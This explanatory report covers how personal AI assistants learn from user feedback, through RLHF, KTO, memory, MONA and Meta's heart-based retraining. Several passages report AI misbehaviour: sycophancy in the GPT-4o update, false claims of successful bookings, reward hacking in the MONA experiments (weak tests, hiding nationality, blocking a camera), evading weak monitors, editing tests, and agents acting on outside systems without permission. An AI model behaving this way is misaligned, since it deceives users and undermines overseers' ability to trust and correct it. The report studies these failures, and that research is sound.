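# Personal AI assistants that learn from human feedback: design choices and safety

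## What is a personal assistant that learns from feedback?

A personal AI assistant is a computer system that uses ordinary language to advise one person and help with everyday tasks, such as drafting a letter, planning a week, explaining a bill or booking a table. Well-known examples are ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot. Developers build these products on large language models, and many keep adjusting them after release, partly according to how users react. This adjustment is usually called "learning from feedback". The term covers several mechanisms that have little in common technically, and the risks depend a good deal on which one a product uses.

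Suppose a tenant asks her assistant how to recover a deposit that her landlord has kept, and it replies with a page of general law. She presses the thumbs-down button, then asks again, adding that she has already written to the landlord twice and wants only the next step. The thumbs-down is *explicit feedback*, a deliberate rating or correction. Her second attempt is *implicit feedback*, behaviour that a developer can treat as a rating, since people seldom repeat a question that got a good answer. Almost every conversation contains some implicit feedback, whereas users choose whether to press a button. But implicit feedback is harder to interpret, because the first reply may have been fine and the tenant may have forgotten to mention the letters.

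### Where the reaction can go

The tenant's assistant runs on a *model*, a program that takes text as input and produces text as output. To produce each word, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software picks one. The input and the model's *weights*, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts, together determine those probabilities. So a developer who wants the model to answer this tenant differently can change the weights or the input. The tenant's reaction to an answer can end up in three places.

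One place to store a tenant's feedback is in the weights of the model that serves everybody. The developer adds her conversation to the training data, and the next version may answer deposit questions more briefly for all tenants, including those who wanted the law explained. Her reaction has little effect among millions of others, and she cannot easily withdraw it. Berrick and Gray (2025) warn in *Concepts in AI Governance*, a Future of Privacy Forum brief, that user data may be difficult to delete once it has been used to train a model.

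The developer could also train weights for her alone. This would probably mean adding a small set of numbers to the shared model, since a full copy for each user would cost far too much. The assistant would become terser for her and stay the same for everyone else. In *It's (Getting) Personal*, a survey of personalisation methods from the Center for Democracy & Technology, Sampson and Bogen (2025) report that developers mostly use fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) for groups of users or for fields such as law and medicine. They call tuning on a single account "conceivable", perhaps on the user's own phone.

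The last destination is a *memory*, which consists of stored notes or past conversations that the software places in the model's input. After the tenant's complaint, the assistant might save a line such as "prefers short answers; in a dispute with her landlord". When she returns a week later, the software puts that line before her new question, and the reply is shorter even though the model's weights haven't changed. Some products save only what the user tells them to, while others pick out facts unprompted. Sampson and Bogen also describe a variant, user modelling, in which another model condenses a person's behaviour, including her corrections and clarifications, into a profile. The profile may be a string of numbers instead of sentences. The tenant can read and delete a sentence, but even the developer may have trouble telling what a numerical profile has captured.

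Her rephrased question can have an effect without any of this. The earlier exchange stays in the model's input for the rest of the conversation, so the next reply may improve. If the software stores nothing, the improvement disappears when she opens a new chat.

### From a thumbs-down to a change in the weights

Training pushes the model to raise a numerical score called the *reward signal*. A complaint about a page of law has to be converted into a number before it can serve as that signal.

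The standard way of getting from human judgements to a score is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF: training a model towards responses that people rate or prefer. In its common form, people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It assigns each response a score *r*, and training adjusts it until the scores match the choices according to

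P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two responses have equal scores, people should choose each about half the time, and if response A leads by 2 points, they should choose it about 88 percent of the time. Once the reward model predicts well enough, the main model generates many new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the main model drifts far from where it started, because the reward model only approximates what people like and becomes less reliable on unfamiliar text.

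The tenant's thumbs-down doesn't fit this scheme well, because she rated a single reply without comparing it with another. A developer can still use it, for instance by training a model to predict how likely a reply is to get a thumbs-up and using that probability as the score. Implicit feedback needs more interpretation. Someone has to decide, for example, that a repeated question counts as half a thumbs-down, and such choices become part of what the model optimises.

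*On-policy data* is training data produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. If the developer has changed the weights since last month, last month's ratings apply to an older version's replies. The current model may make mistakes that those ratings don't cover because no user has yet had the chance to reject them. A live product can supply reactions to the current version every day, but they are on-policy only if the developer trains on them before the version changes. The maker of the code editor Cursor tries to do this with its coding model.

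### Before release, between releases, during use

People use the word "learning" for all of the following, and much confusion comes from it.

Every assistant learns before its release. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists pre-training, post-training, and then evaluation and improvement after deployment. In pre-training, a model adjusts its weights to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which requires no human ratings. Post-training teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions, and is traditionally the stage where developers use RLHF with paid raters. If a developer never altered the model after that, the assistant would still have learned from human feedback, but not from its users' feedback.

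In periodic retraining, the developer collects users' conversations and ratings for a while, trains a new version on them, checks it and releases it. Between releases, the weights stay the same for every user. Releases may be months or hours apart, but each new version always exists before any user has it, so someone can test it first.

With continual adaptation, the assistant changes while the person uses it, without a new release. Memory already works like this, and weights trained for one person could too. By Friday, the tenant's assistant has notes about her that did not exist on Monday, so nobody at the company has examined it in quite that state.

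Product announcements rarely distinguish between memory and changes to a model's weights. When OpenAI widened access to its "dots" in December 2026, its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* described them as proactive personal assistants that "learn what matters to you". According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026), dots use context from a person's earlier conversations to remember preferences. This is a form of memory, and nothing in the description requires changing the model's weights.

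### Users and paid annotators as judges

The most obvious reason developers want users' reactions is that they cost almost nothing. Annotators, people hired to rate or compare responses, are paid for every judgement, while users react in the course of getting help. If an assistant had a billion weekly users and one in a thousand of them pressed a rating button once a week, the developer would get a million ratings a week.

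The reactions also come from real use, whereas annotators mostly judge prompts that someone chose to collect. What people ask of an assistant changes over time. In The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, Adam Fry, an OpenAI product lead, says that early users mostly wanted help with writing and coding, and that over the past year users moved into looking up people and products and asking about finance and health. Test prompts from the earlier period would miss much of this newer use.

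Feedback also allows personalisation. No annotator can tell whether a short answer suited this tenant, and Sampson and Bogen note that generic models are often poor at surfacing the details most relevant to a specific user. Berrick and Gray observe that providers also expect personalisation to bring longer sessions and more paying customers. A reply can serve those ends without helping the tenant.

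Users' ratings differ from annotators' ratings in more than cost, however. The tenant has a stake in the answer, which makes her a better judge in one respect: she will eventually learn whether the advice got her money back, and an annotator never will. But she rates the answer a minute after reading it, long before the landlord replies, and at that point she may well prefer to hear that she is in the right. An annotator doesn't care who keeps the deposit. He usually works from written instructions, can compare two answers side by side and take time to look up the law, and the company can check his ratings against those of colleagues. The tenant sees one answer, without instructions, and she asked because she did not know the law.

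The other difference is that a personal assistant's input may include information about the person rating its replies. The tenant's assistant may have information about her history, temper and opinion of landlords, whereas a model's input normally contains nothing about an annotator who rates its response to a stranger's question. Training on approval can then favour replies that suit the person rating them. A model can also learn annotators' average tastes, but it cannot tailor an answer to a rater it has no information about. How much trouble this causes is an empirical question, and there has been at least one conspicuous failure, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered users.

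### Which systems count, and how many people use them

The most careful definition comes from Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024). It defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, in line with that user's expectations. In the paper's example, an assistant books a restaurant by asking about cuisine and time, looking at the calendar, searching the web, checking its options with the user and filling in the restaurant's form.

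Several choices in this definition matter for feedback. It concerns what a system is supposed to do, so an assistant that sends the wrong email is still an assistant, though a malfunctioning one. Gabriel and colleagues considered requiring that an assistant promote its user's well-being or autonomy but decided against it, partly because people reasonably disagree about what assistants should do. An assistant that pleases its user but harms her therefore still qualifies. An assistant is also supposed to meet its user's expectations, which go beyond her literal instructions. It should avoid actions that would surprise her and check with her before taking an unexpected step. A rating is fairly direct evidence of whether a reply met her expectations, but much weaker evidence of whether the reply was good for her.

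Gabriel and colleagues call an assistant *personal* when it mainly helps one individual. One shared by a family or a small firm might be semi-personal, and a shop's customer-service bot, which serves anyone who uses it, is impersonal. This report covers personal assistants, including those that only talk. Gabriel and colleagues' definition centres on action, but much of what people want from ChatGPT is conversation and advice, and a system that only talks can learn from feedback just as well.

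OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the most recent first-hand figure for the scale of use, 1.2 billion weekly users on 29 September 2026. The company repeated the number in December and added that more than 100 million people or accounts pay. It said it had passed one billion weekly users only in August. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, reported customers rather than weekly users. It disclosed about 40 million when it went public in November, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), but did not separate consumers from businesses.

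These totals measure reach, and most of the people counted presumably use a chat window. Dots come closer to the DeepMind definition. According to Mediasat, they are always on, watch a user's email and calendar for changes she may have missed, browse the web on their own remote computers, and can pay for things once she confirms. A developer could in principle learn from each confirmation or refusal.

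### What the companies disclose

Memory features are now common. Berrick and Gray collected the companies' own descriptions of them in 2025. Meta AI can remember what a user tells it and pick up details from context, so someone who once mentioned being vegan gets vegan recipes later. Microsoft's Copilot keeps preferences, working style and recurring topics. Google lets Gemini draw on a person's other Google services, starting with Search. This personalises responses using existing records more than remembered conversations. Sampson and Bogen show that Anthropic invites users to write down preferences for Claude to take into account.

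An assistant's memory is separate from any training the company does on users' conversations and ratings. A product can have both, as ChatGPT does.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. The setting is called "Improve the model for everyone", which is accurate because the training changes weights that all users share. Opting out applies only to new conversations and, according to OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*, does not delete old ones. Temporary Chat, which leaves no history, keeps a conversation out of both memory and training. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless the organisation opts in.

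Even if a user has opted out of training, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around any answer the user rates thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If the tenant had opted out, rephrasing her question would have kept the dispute with her landlord out of the training data, but rating the answer would have made the whole conversation available, including anything she had said about him earlier. In describing this rule, OpenAI does not say how it turns a thumbs-down into a score, how much one rating counts, or whether it treats a repeated question as a rating.

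## How does it differ from a general-purpose agent?

A general-purpose agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue an assigned task over many steps. Developers judge it mainly by whether it completes the task. If a programmer asks it to repair a broken program, a script can run the program's tests and count how many pass, so nobody has to rate the result. A script can't check a personal assistant's reply to a tenant about her deposit in the same way, because whether the reply suits her depends largely on her. Her reaction is often the only evidence the developer gets.

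The same model can serve as a personal assistant or a general-purpose agent, depending on how developers set up the training and the product. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a single system to train both OpenClaw, a personal agent that people use on their own computers, and several general agents that run in the cloud. The table below draws partly on that paper's comparison and shows each kind in its pure form, which few current products match exactly.

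| Design choice | Personal assistant | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | The user's reaction | A result that a program can check |
| When the score arrives | Seconds or minutes after a reply | At the end of the task, sometimes also after each step |
| How many steps it plans | One reply at a time | Ten, thirty or many more actions |
| What it may touch | The conversation and its own memory | Files, websites and software, often in a disposable copy |
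| What the judge can see | The reply, and little of the work behind it | Whatever the developer wrote the check to look at |
| Whom it serves | One person, whose tastes are part of the goal | Whoever set the task |

A personal assistant gets much less feedback than a general-purpose agent. Wang and colleagues describe the feedback from one person's device as sparse, session-based and highly personalised. Someone might ask for help on Monday evening and not again until Thursday. Their general-purpose agents run in the cloud in many copies at once, with 128 for command-line tasks and 64 each for operating a graphical interface and fixing software. Nearly everything these copies do produces machine-readable output, such as a test result or an error message.

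A personal assistant's feedback is sparse because its user writes to it only occasionally, but most of its replies can still be scored. In OpenClaw-RL, a judge model reads the user's next message and scores the previous reply +1, −1 or 0. An agent that gets only one score at the end of a long task has less feedback on each step, so Wang and colleagues add step-by-step scores to the final result for their general agents. This raised performance from 0.19 to 0.25 for agents that call tools and from 0.31 to 0.33 for agents that operate graphical interfaces.

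The number of steps doesn't reliably distinguish a personal agent from a general-purpose one either. Wang and colleagues list the horizon, or task length, as "long" for the personal agent and for most of the general ones, since an assistant with tools may take many actions before it replies.

The access a system is given matters more for safety. If an agent deletes the wrong folder in a cloud copy, the developer can discard that copy, but an assistant connected to someone's email is working on that person's only inbox.

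Neither users nor test scripts can check everything. A user reads the assistant's account of its work, which may be wrong. A test script checks the result itself, but only the parts its author thought of, and an agent could pass by editing the tests.

Whether a personal assistant's reply is good depends on the user. Wang and colleagues used a language model to play three users with different tastes, including a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading and rejected anything under 100 tokens (perhaps 75 words), and a teacher who wanted warm comments such as "well done!" A reply that pleased one could easily fail with the other, while the result of a software test doesn't depend on who asked for the repair.

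### Booking a flight under two scores

Suppose a user writes, "Book me a flight to Lisbon on Friday, under £150." The assistant searches, chooses a fare, fills in her details, pays and reports back. The developer could score the assistant's work by her rating of the final message or by a script that checks whether the airline holds a valid ticket in her name, but the two scores soon diverge.

| What happened | Her likely rating | Ticket check |
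|---|---|---|
| Good flight, clear message | Thumbs-up | 1 |
| Payment failed, message claims success | Thumbs-up | 0 |
| Payment failed, message admits it | Thumbs-down or nothing | 0 |
| Valid ticket, but for 5 a.m. | Thumbs-down | 1 |
| Nothing under £150, so the assistant asks what to do | Mixed | 0 |

The rating arrives within a minute and reflects things the script leaves out, such as whether the time suits her and the message is easy to follow. But she gives it before she has seen a boarding pass. If the airline's site rejected her card and the assistant reported a booking anyway, she would find out days later, when her thumbs-up might already be in the training data. Training on such ratings would favour false reports over honest ones, and models trained on simulated bookings have learned to make false reports.

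The ticket check catches the false report at once, but it rewards any route to a ticket. If the checking script omits the price limit, a £340 fare would get full marks. The agent gets no reward for stopping to ask, so training would push it to buy something, perhaps with a card she had saved for another purpose. Training is also harder in practice because one score has to cover the whole sequence from search to payment. The developer would need many attempts, probably on an imitation of the airline's site, before training could distinguish the steps that had helped.

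A developer could combine the two by counting the thumbs-up only if the ticket exists. This removes the reward for lying about the payment, but the assistant might still talk the user into a flight she later regrets. Another rating after the trip would help, but it would arrive weeks late and depend partly on things the assistant can't control, such as the weather in Lisbon.

Consumer products already use ratings to find out whether tasks succeeded. Google's *Put Gemini to work for you*, which announced new task features for its Gemini assistant in November 2026, asks users to press thumbs-down when a task fails to complete or "misses the mark". But a user can report a missing ticket this way only if she notices it is missing.

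### The argument for short-term approval

The false booking makes the ticket check look like the safer score. However, an influential argument against this concerns systems capable enough to find strategies that their developers neither foresaw nor understand.

A goal-directed agent chooses whichever action it expects to bring about some outcome, while an approval-directed agent chooses the action that a human overseer would rate most highly if she thought it over. The approval-directed agent therefore has no reason to choose a brilliant plan that she can't understand. The hope is that if she rates carelessly, it will only do careless work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work hard against her. The idea is older than today's assistants. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites Paul Christiano's 2014 work on approval-directed agents as a forerunner of its own method.

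Applied to training, the argument has five premises:

1. Training on a distant outcome rewards any sequence of steps that ends in a high score, including sequences that nobody understands.
2. If only approval of the current step counts, a step that secretly prepares a later payoff earns nothing extra.
3. The judge can tell whether a step is a good one.
4. The judge does not approve of harmful steps.
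5. A model will not do what its training gave it no incentive to do.

If all five hold, an assistant trained on short-term approval should be less likely to carry out a long and harmful plan.

The best evidence for the claims about training incentives comes from MONA itself. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the work comes from Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model in situation *s* learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

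r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

A model trained with MONA learns to maximise

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The optimisation is short-sighted because later rewards drop out, and any foresight has to come from the overseer. In the flight example, suppose that switching off the user's purchase alerts during the search made it more likely that a dubious payment would go through at the end. Ordinary training on the final ticket could reinforce the switch. Under MONA it gets whatever score an overseer gives to "switch off her alerts", and the later ticket adds nothing to it.

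Farquhar and colleagues tested this on *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a model earns undeserved reward through steps that work only in combination. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then the code, which the researchers scored on those tests. Ordinary training produced correct but very easy tests, followed by bad code that passed them. MONA earned a lower score during training but did better on a separate set of good tests, although both methods used the same rewards.

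In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, and they penalised any mention of it. The model trained in the ordinary way evaded the penalty by describing identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same.

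The remaining experiment was a simple grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the results released with MONA's code. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 percent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 percent, while MONA with perfect approval led to cheating in 0 percent and the intended behaviour in 99.9 percent.

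The researchers designed these small experiments to invite cheating. The language-model tasks had two steps each, and in the programming task the researchers prompted the model to believe it was a bad programmer, so that training had room to improve its performance. Still, the experiments show fairly clearly that outcome-based training can produce a hidden plan, and that cutting off later rewards removes the incentive to learn it.

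User feedback may not bring the same benefit. In MONA, approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the result that a fixed copy of the model reached from the rewritten application, the model cheated again, because it learned to pass the nationality to that copy without incurring the penalty. A user who writes "the airline has no record of me" is also reporting a consequence of the assistant's action. And if a developer rewards replies when users return the next week or renew a subscription, the assistant is learning from a distant outcome, even if the company calls it user feedback.

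### Testing the other premises

Users often cannot tell whether a step is a good one. The tenant could not judge a legal step, and the traveller rates a booking she hasn't checked. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot fix reward hacking that takes only one step. Their example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user more than the facts support. A flattering reply earns approval immediately, so there is no long plan for MONA to interrupt. Their proof shows that the model still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for instance by making a rater think the action will turn out well.

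An obvious remedy is to show raters more before they judge. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed reducing sycophancy by showing raters a simulated outcome first. Farquhar and colleagues object that such hindsight makes multi-step hacking possible again, and they prefer to combine foresight with better tools to help people judge each step. For personal assistants, this disagreement is hard to settle in general. Today's assistants flatter people far more often than they carry out hidden plans, which favours hindsight, but a system that could plan over months would strengthen the objection.

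Heath tested imperfect approval by replacing the perfect overseer in the grid game with one that had learned from examples. He saw no cheating, but the best run did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time and mostly just failed. This fits the hope that poor approval makes an agent ineffective rather than hostile, but the evidence is weak. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, so it may have learned too little. His overseer also subtracted points for the predicted chance of cheating, so it already had examples of what to look for, which a user rating a new kind of trick would not have.

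Even a well-informed user may approve of harm. One of the simulated users in OpenClaw-RL was a student who wanted homework done without any sign that an AI had done it. The student asked for a revision whenever an answer contained bold text, numbered lists or a boxed result, and training moved the model towards answers that avoided them. This taught the model to help deceive a teacher, who had no say in the rating. A shorter horizon would not prevent this, because the student's approval was already prompt and accurate and covered one reply at a time. The approval argument works best with an overseer who is responsible for the effects on everyone, whereas a personal assistant's user is accountable mostly to herself.

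The last premise, that a model will not do what its training gave it no incentive to do, is wrong as it stands. Pre-training has already exposed the model to negotiations, frauds and battle plans, and the knowledge needed for longer plans can survive later training on single replies. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA only removes an incentive that reinforcement learning would have added. They point out that models trained to predict one word at a time still write coherent paragraphs, and that a model with an acquired "character" might pursue strategies its training never directly encouraged. A user can also ask for a long plan. "Keep at the airline until it refunds me" requires weeks of persistence, even if the model was trained over a short horizon.

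The method also has a drawback, which is that an agent that learns only what its overseer can appreciate will miss good strategies that would have surprised her. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which top players at first thought was a mistake. For this reason, and because the stakes were still low, they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare disguised failures are unacceptable, because a model trained against a weak monitor may learn to evade it.

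They add that a step should be no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and suggest a turn of dialogue as a natural unit. This works reasonably well for a chatbot that answers questions, because the user can read the whole reply, even if she misjudges it. It works much less well for an agent when one reply reports on an afternoon of work the user didn't see.

### Assistants with accounts and background tasks

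By late 2026, the largest consumer assistants had begun to work that way. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse for adults on 8 September, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). OpenAI presented its dots three weeks later. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists both travel arrangements, a classic assistant's errand, and debugging computer systems, a classic agent's task, among their uses. On 17 November, Google added a switch between Chat and Task to Gemini's home screen. ENTER.CO's *Gemini Tasks ya hace diligencias por ti, pero Colombia quedó por fuera* explains that Task is the new name for Spark, a separate agent Google had shown earlier in the year.

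Most of the old limits on what an assistant could access are gone. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026), each Muse has its own virtual computer in the cloud, where it can open a browser, fill in forms and chase a refund, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Dots work with more than 10,000 plug-ins, including Gmail and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI розширила доступ до Dots* (2026). In Google's example, Gemini called two car dealerships at once, waited on hold, found a free Friday morning in the user's calendar and booked a service appointment, all in under five minutes.

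A developer could use a script to check for that appointment, just as for the plane ticket. Assistants can therefore also produce a result that exists outside the conversation, which has traditionally been an advantage of general-purpose agents. It is hard to tell from companies' announcements whether they train on such results. On some websites, Gemini completes most of the task and then returns control to the user to press the last button, so a missing ticket wouldn't prove that the assistant had failed.

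The companies' disclosures concern conversations more than results. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) states that the company uses people's interactions with Muse to develop and improve its AI unless they opt out. Meta removes certain details, such as names and phone numbers, and leaves out interactions that contain private messages such as emails. This protects privacy but presumably also excludes many cases in which an email would have shown whether the task succeeded.

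Users can see more of the work than before. Muse keeps a record of everything it has done and plans to do, and lets people watch it browse. Dots have a view of active tasks where users can stop any task. Most people will probably read the final message and skip the record, since supervising every click would defeat the purpose of delegating.

The companies rely more on approval before the agent acts. Muse needs permission for every purchase, but users can decide whether it must ask each time for other tasks. Gemini asks for confirmation or advance approval before it presses "Buy", and has an "Always allow" setting for routine steps. OpenAI's payment feature shows the merchant, items, total and card, then requires a face or fingerprint scan, according to Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026).

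These confirmations come closer to the approval in MONA than a thumbs-up does, because the user judges a proposed action before its consequences are known. If a developer trained on them, a refusal would be an unusually clear signal, because the user saw the £340 fare and rejected it. But a confirmation covers only what the screen shows, and confirmations become less valuable as people grant standing permissions. OpenAI plans to let users delegate purchases in advance within limits on spending, product type and time. With each such permission, the assistant takes a larger step between approvals and the user has less to judge.

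Eastern Eye's *Meta is bringing its AI shopping assistant Muse to the UK* cites a Reuters report that Muse produced a message with incorrect bank balances during internal testing. Meta attributed most of the reported problems to a bug that it had since fixed. A user could catch this error by checking her banking app, but if the message looked plausible, she might well rate it highly without checking. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, said on 24 November that companies offering such agents must clearly explain their limitations and risks.

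All these safeguards depend on a user being there to grant or refuse permission. In several cases in 2026, agents that AI developers were running for their own tests or training acted on outside systems without permission, with no customer confirmation screen to stop them.

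## How do many users' reactions change a shared model?

When a user refuses a purchase on a confirmation screen, she stops only that purchase. Her reactions can change the model for everyone only through retraining, and the people who use each new version then supply the next round of reactions.

Two reports by Meta researchers describe this loop in unusual detail. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI assistant partly on heart reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers fifteen successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. People use these characters more for entertainment and company than for errands, but the steps are nearly the same.

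### From the log to the next version

The software first has to log the conversation, because a developer can't use a thumbs-down without the reply it refers to and the question that led to it. Han and colleagues also kept up to ten earlier turns.

Developers then have to turn each reaction into a number. Han and colleagues scored a reply 1 if the user gave it a heart and 0 otherwise, so a tenant who got perfect advice but didn't react counted the same as one who was unhappy with the reply. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant a week or two later, which is as much a commercial reason as a measure of quality. They then trained a reward model on a million examples to predict how likely a reply is to get a heart. Only about one message in a thousand gets one, so they oversampled replies with hearts until these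 made up a tenth of the data.

Before training, developers filter the data. Nie and colleagues remove conversations that fail privacy or safety checks, thin out near-duplicates and limit each character to 3 percent of the sample. Developers might also look for poisoned feedback, which people submit to corrupt the model. Filtering has limits, though. Users seldom put a heart on a refusal, even a proper one, so Han and colleagues tried using a safety classifier to remove such examples. This barely helped, and they left most of the data unchanged.

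The researchers instead combined the predicted hearts with other reward signals. A helpfulness score, learned from annotators' comparisons, had a weight of 0.7, and a safety score had a weight of 0.3. They trained three versions of the model, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts. Such weights are hard to set well, and OpenAI got them wrong in its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Han and colleagues updated the model's weights by having it write four replies to each prompt, then training it to produce more replies like the highest-scoring one. Each round took one to two days on 256 high-end graphics processors. Nie and colleagues use users' reactions less directly. Their main reward comes from annotators' preferences, and predicted user reactions only help select which replies go into the training examples.

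Han and colleagues found that, across ten earlier versions, their reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the real change in hearts. They then ran an A/B test, giving each new version to randomly chosen users. Hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the lower weight and by 28 percent with the higher one. Since only one reply in a thousand had received a heart before, the larger gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score fell by 4 and 16 percent, respectively, and the rate of safety violations on adversarial prompts rose from 11.4 percent to nearly 13 percent in both versions.

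The researchers also read the replies. People often put a heart on a friendly goodbye, and the share of replies containing "bye" had risen from 0.72 percent to 2.8 percent in the version with the most weight on hearts. In one conversation, that version said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't left. The researchers could not have found this problem from the predicted heart score, because the goodbyes raised it.

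If a version passes, the developer deploys it and starts collecting data again. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model twice, once on prompts from the latest version's conversations and once on prompts from older ones, and the newer prompts led to 10.6 percent more use per active user. But repeating this cycle also gives the model more chances to exploit errors in the reward model. Although version 12 beat its predecessor in a record 70.7 percent of the reward model's comparisons on user traffic, use per active user fell by 2.9 percent. The team now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

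### Ratings that come one at a time

The tenant gave a thumbs-down to one reply and had no second reply to the same question to compare it with. Pairing that rating with another user's thumbs-up on a recipe wouldn't help, because engineers couldn't tell whether the replies or the questions caused the difference. Such labels are called *unpaired*, and training on them requires a method that can use each label by itself.

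A reward model that predicts hearts is one such method. To test how much accuracy it loses by learning from single replies, Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons and removed one reply from each pair. The reward model trained on what remained was only about 3 percent less accurate at picking the better reply. This is encouraging, but annotators had produced those labels by comparing replies side by side, so the test measures the effect of losing the second reply but doesn't account for careless clicks.

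Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, dispense with the reward model and train the main model directly on replies marked good or bad. The K and T stand for Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss against some reference point. If likes and dislikes have equal weight, the loss for one rated reply is

1 − σ(fβ[r − z₀]),

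and training adjusts the model's weights to make the average loss smaller. The symbols mean the following.

- f is +1 if the user liked the reply and −1 if she disliked it.
- r is the natural logarithm of a ratio: the reply's probability under the new model, divided by its probability under the *reference model*, usually a frozen copy from before this round of training. It is zero if the probability hasn't changed and positive if the reply has become more likely.
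- z₀ is the average of r over replies that the new model would itself write. It measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model and plays the part of the reference point.
- β is a positive number that sets how quickly the loss levels off as r moves away from z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest 0.1 as a default.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

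At the start of training the two models are identical, so r and z₀ are both zero and every reply has a loss of 0.500. Suppose a user liked a short answer about deposits, and training doubles its probability while z₀ stays at about zero. Then r is 0.693, β times r is 0.069, and the loss drops to 0.483. If the user had disliked the answer, doubling its probability would have raised the loss to 0.517, and halving it would have lowered the loss to 0.483.

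Users rarely give equal numbers of likes and dislikes, and a developer can correct for this by weighting the loss for each kind differently. With one like for every ten dislikes, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest counting each like 10 to 15 times. In one experiment, they discarded 90 percent of the liked replies, and a small Llama model trained with KTO on the remaining data still did at least as well as one trained on the complete pairs with a standard comparison method. They suggest giving dislikes more total weight when avoiding bad output matters most.

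KTO also tolerates mistaken ratings. When a liked reply has become extremely improbable under the new model, it lies on the flat part of the curve and hardly affects training. This helps if somebody pressed the wrong button. But KTO treats a correct rating that conflicts with most of the others the same way, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the model may fail to learn hard but necessary lessons. They also prove that when people disagree about two replies to the same prompt, KTO with equal weights shifts the model towards the majority's choice. In a shared model, the tenants who wanted the law explained would then get the short answer too.

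Most of this evidence comes from research datasets in which Ethayarajh and colleagues split comparisons into single labels. It shows that a model can learn well from unpaired labels, but it doesn't show that clicks in a live product are equally informative. Neither Meta team reports using KTO.

### What the pull towards the reference model does

A model that people have rated on a few million replies also has to answer questions nobody rated. It learned most of its grammar, facts and refusals earlier, and thumbs data contains little about them. If training pursued the ratings alone, it could damage any of these without the score showing it. The pull towards the reference model limits such damage. In ordinary RLHF it is the penalty for drifting, and training maximises

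average reward − β × drift,

where drift is the same average that KTO calls z₀. A change in behaviour has to earn more reward than it costs in drift, and a larger β holds the model closer to where it began.

In KTO the drift serves as a baseline instead. Suppose training makes the model terser on every subject, until z₀ reaches 0.693. The liked short answer has still doubled in probability, but r − z₀ is now zero and the loss is back at 0.500. Training gets ahead only by raising liked replies more than replies in general, which should favour learning what was good about them. The value of β matters here as well. To bring the loss on a liked reply down to 0.1 with z₀ at zero, training would have to make the reply 81 times as likely if β is 0.5, and about 3.5 billion times as likely if β is 0.1. (Such ratios are less absurd than they sound, because the probability of a whole reply is the product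 of hundreds of small ones.)

The pull limits good and bad changes alike, so it preserves the old model's faults along with its safeguards. Because drift is an average over all replies, a large change confined to a rare kind of question, such as one about overdoses, adds very little to it.

The penalty's effect also depends on which reference model the developer uses. Nie and colleagues use a running average of the starting model and later checkpoints (saved versions), so the reference moves as the model changes. If each release became the reference for the next, the penalty would limit how far the model moved in each release but not how far it moved in total. A habit that became 10 percent more likely with each release would be more than 20 times as likely after 34 releases, or about a week at one release every five hours.

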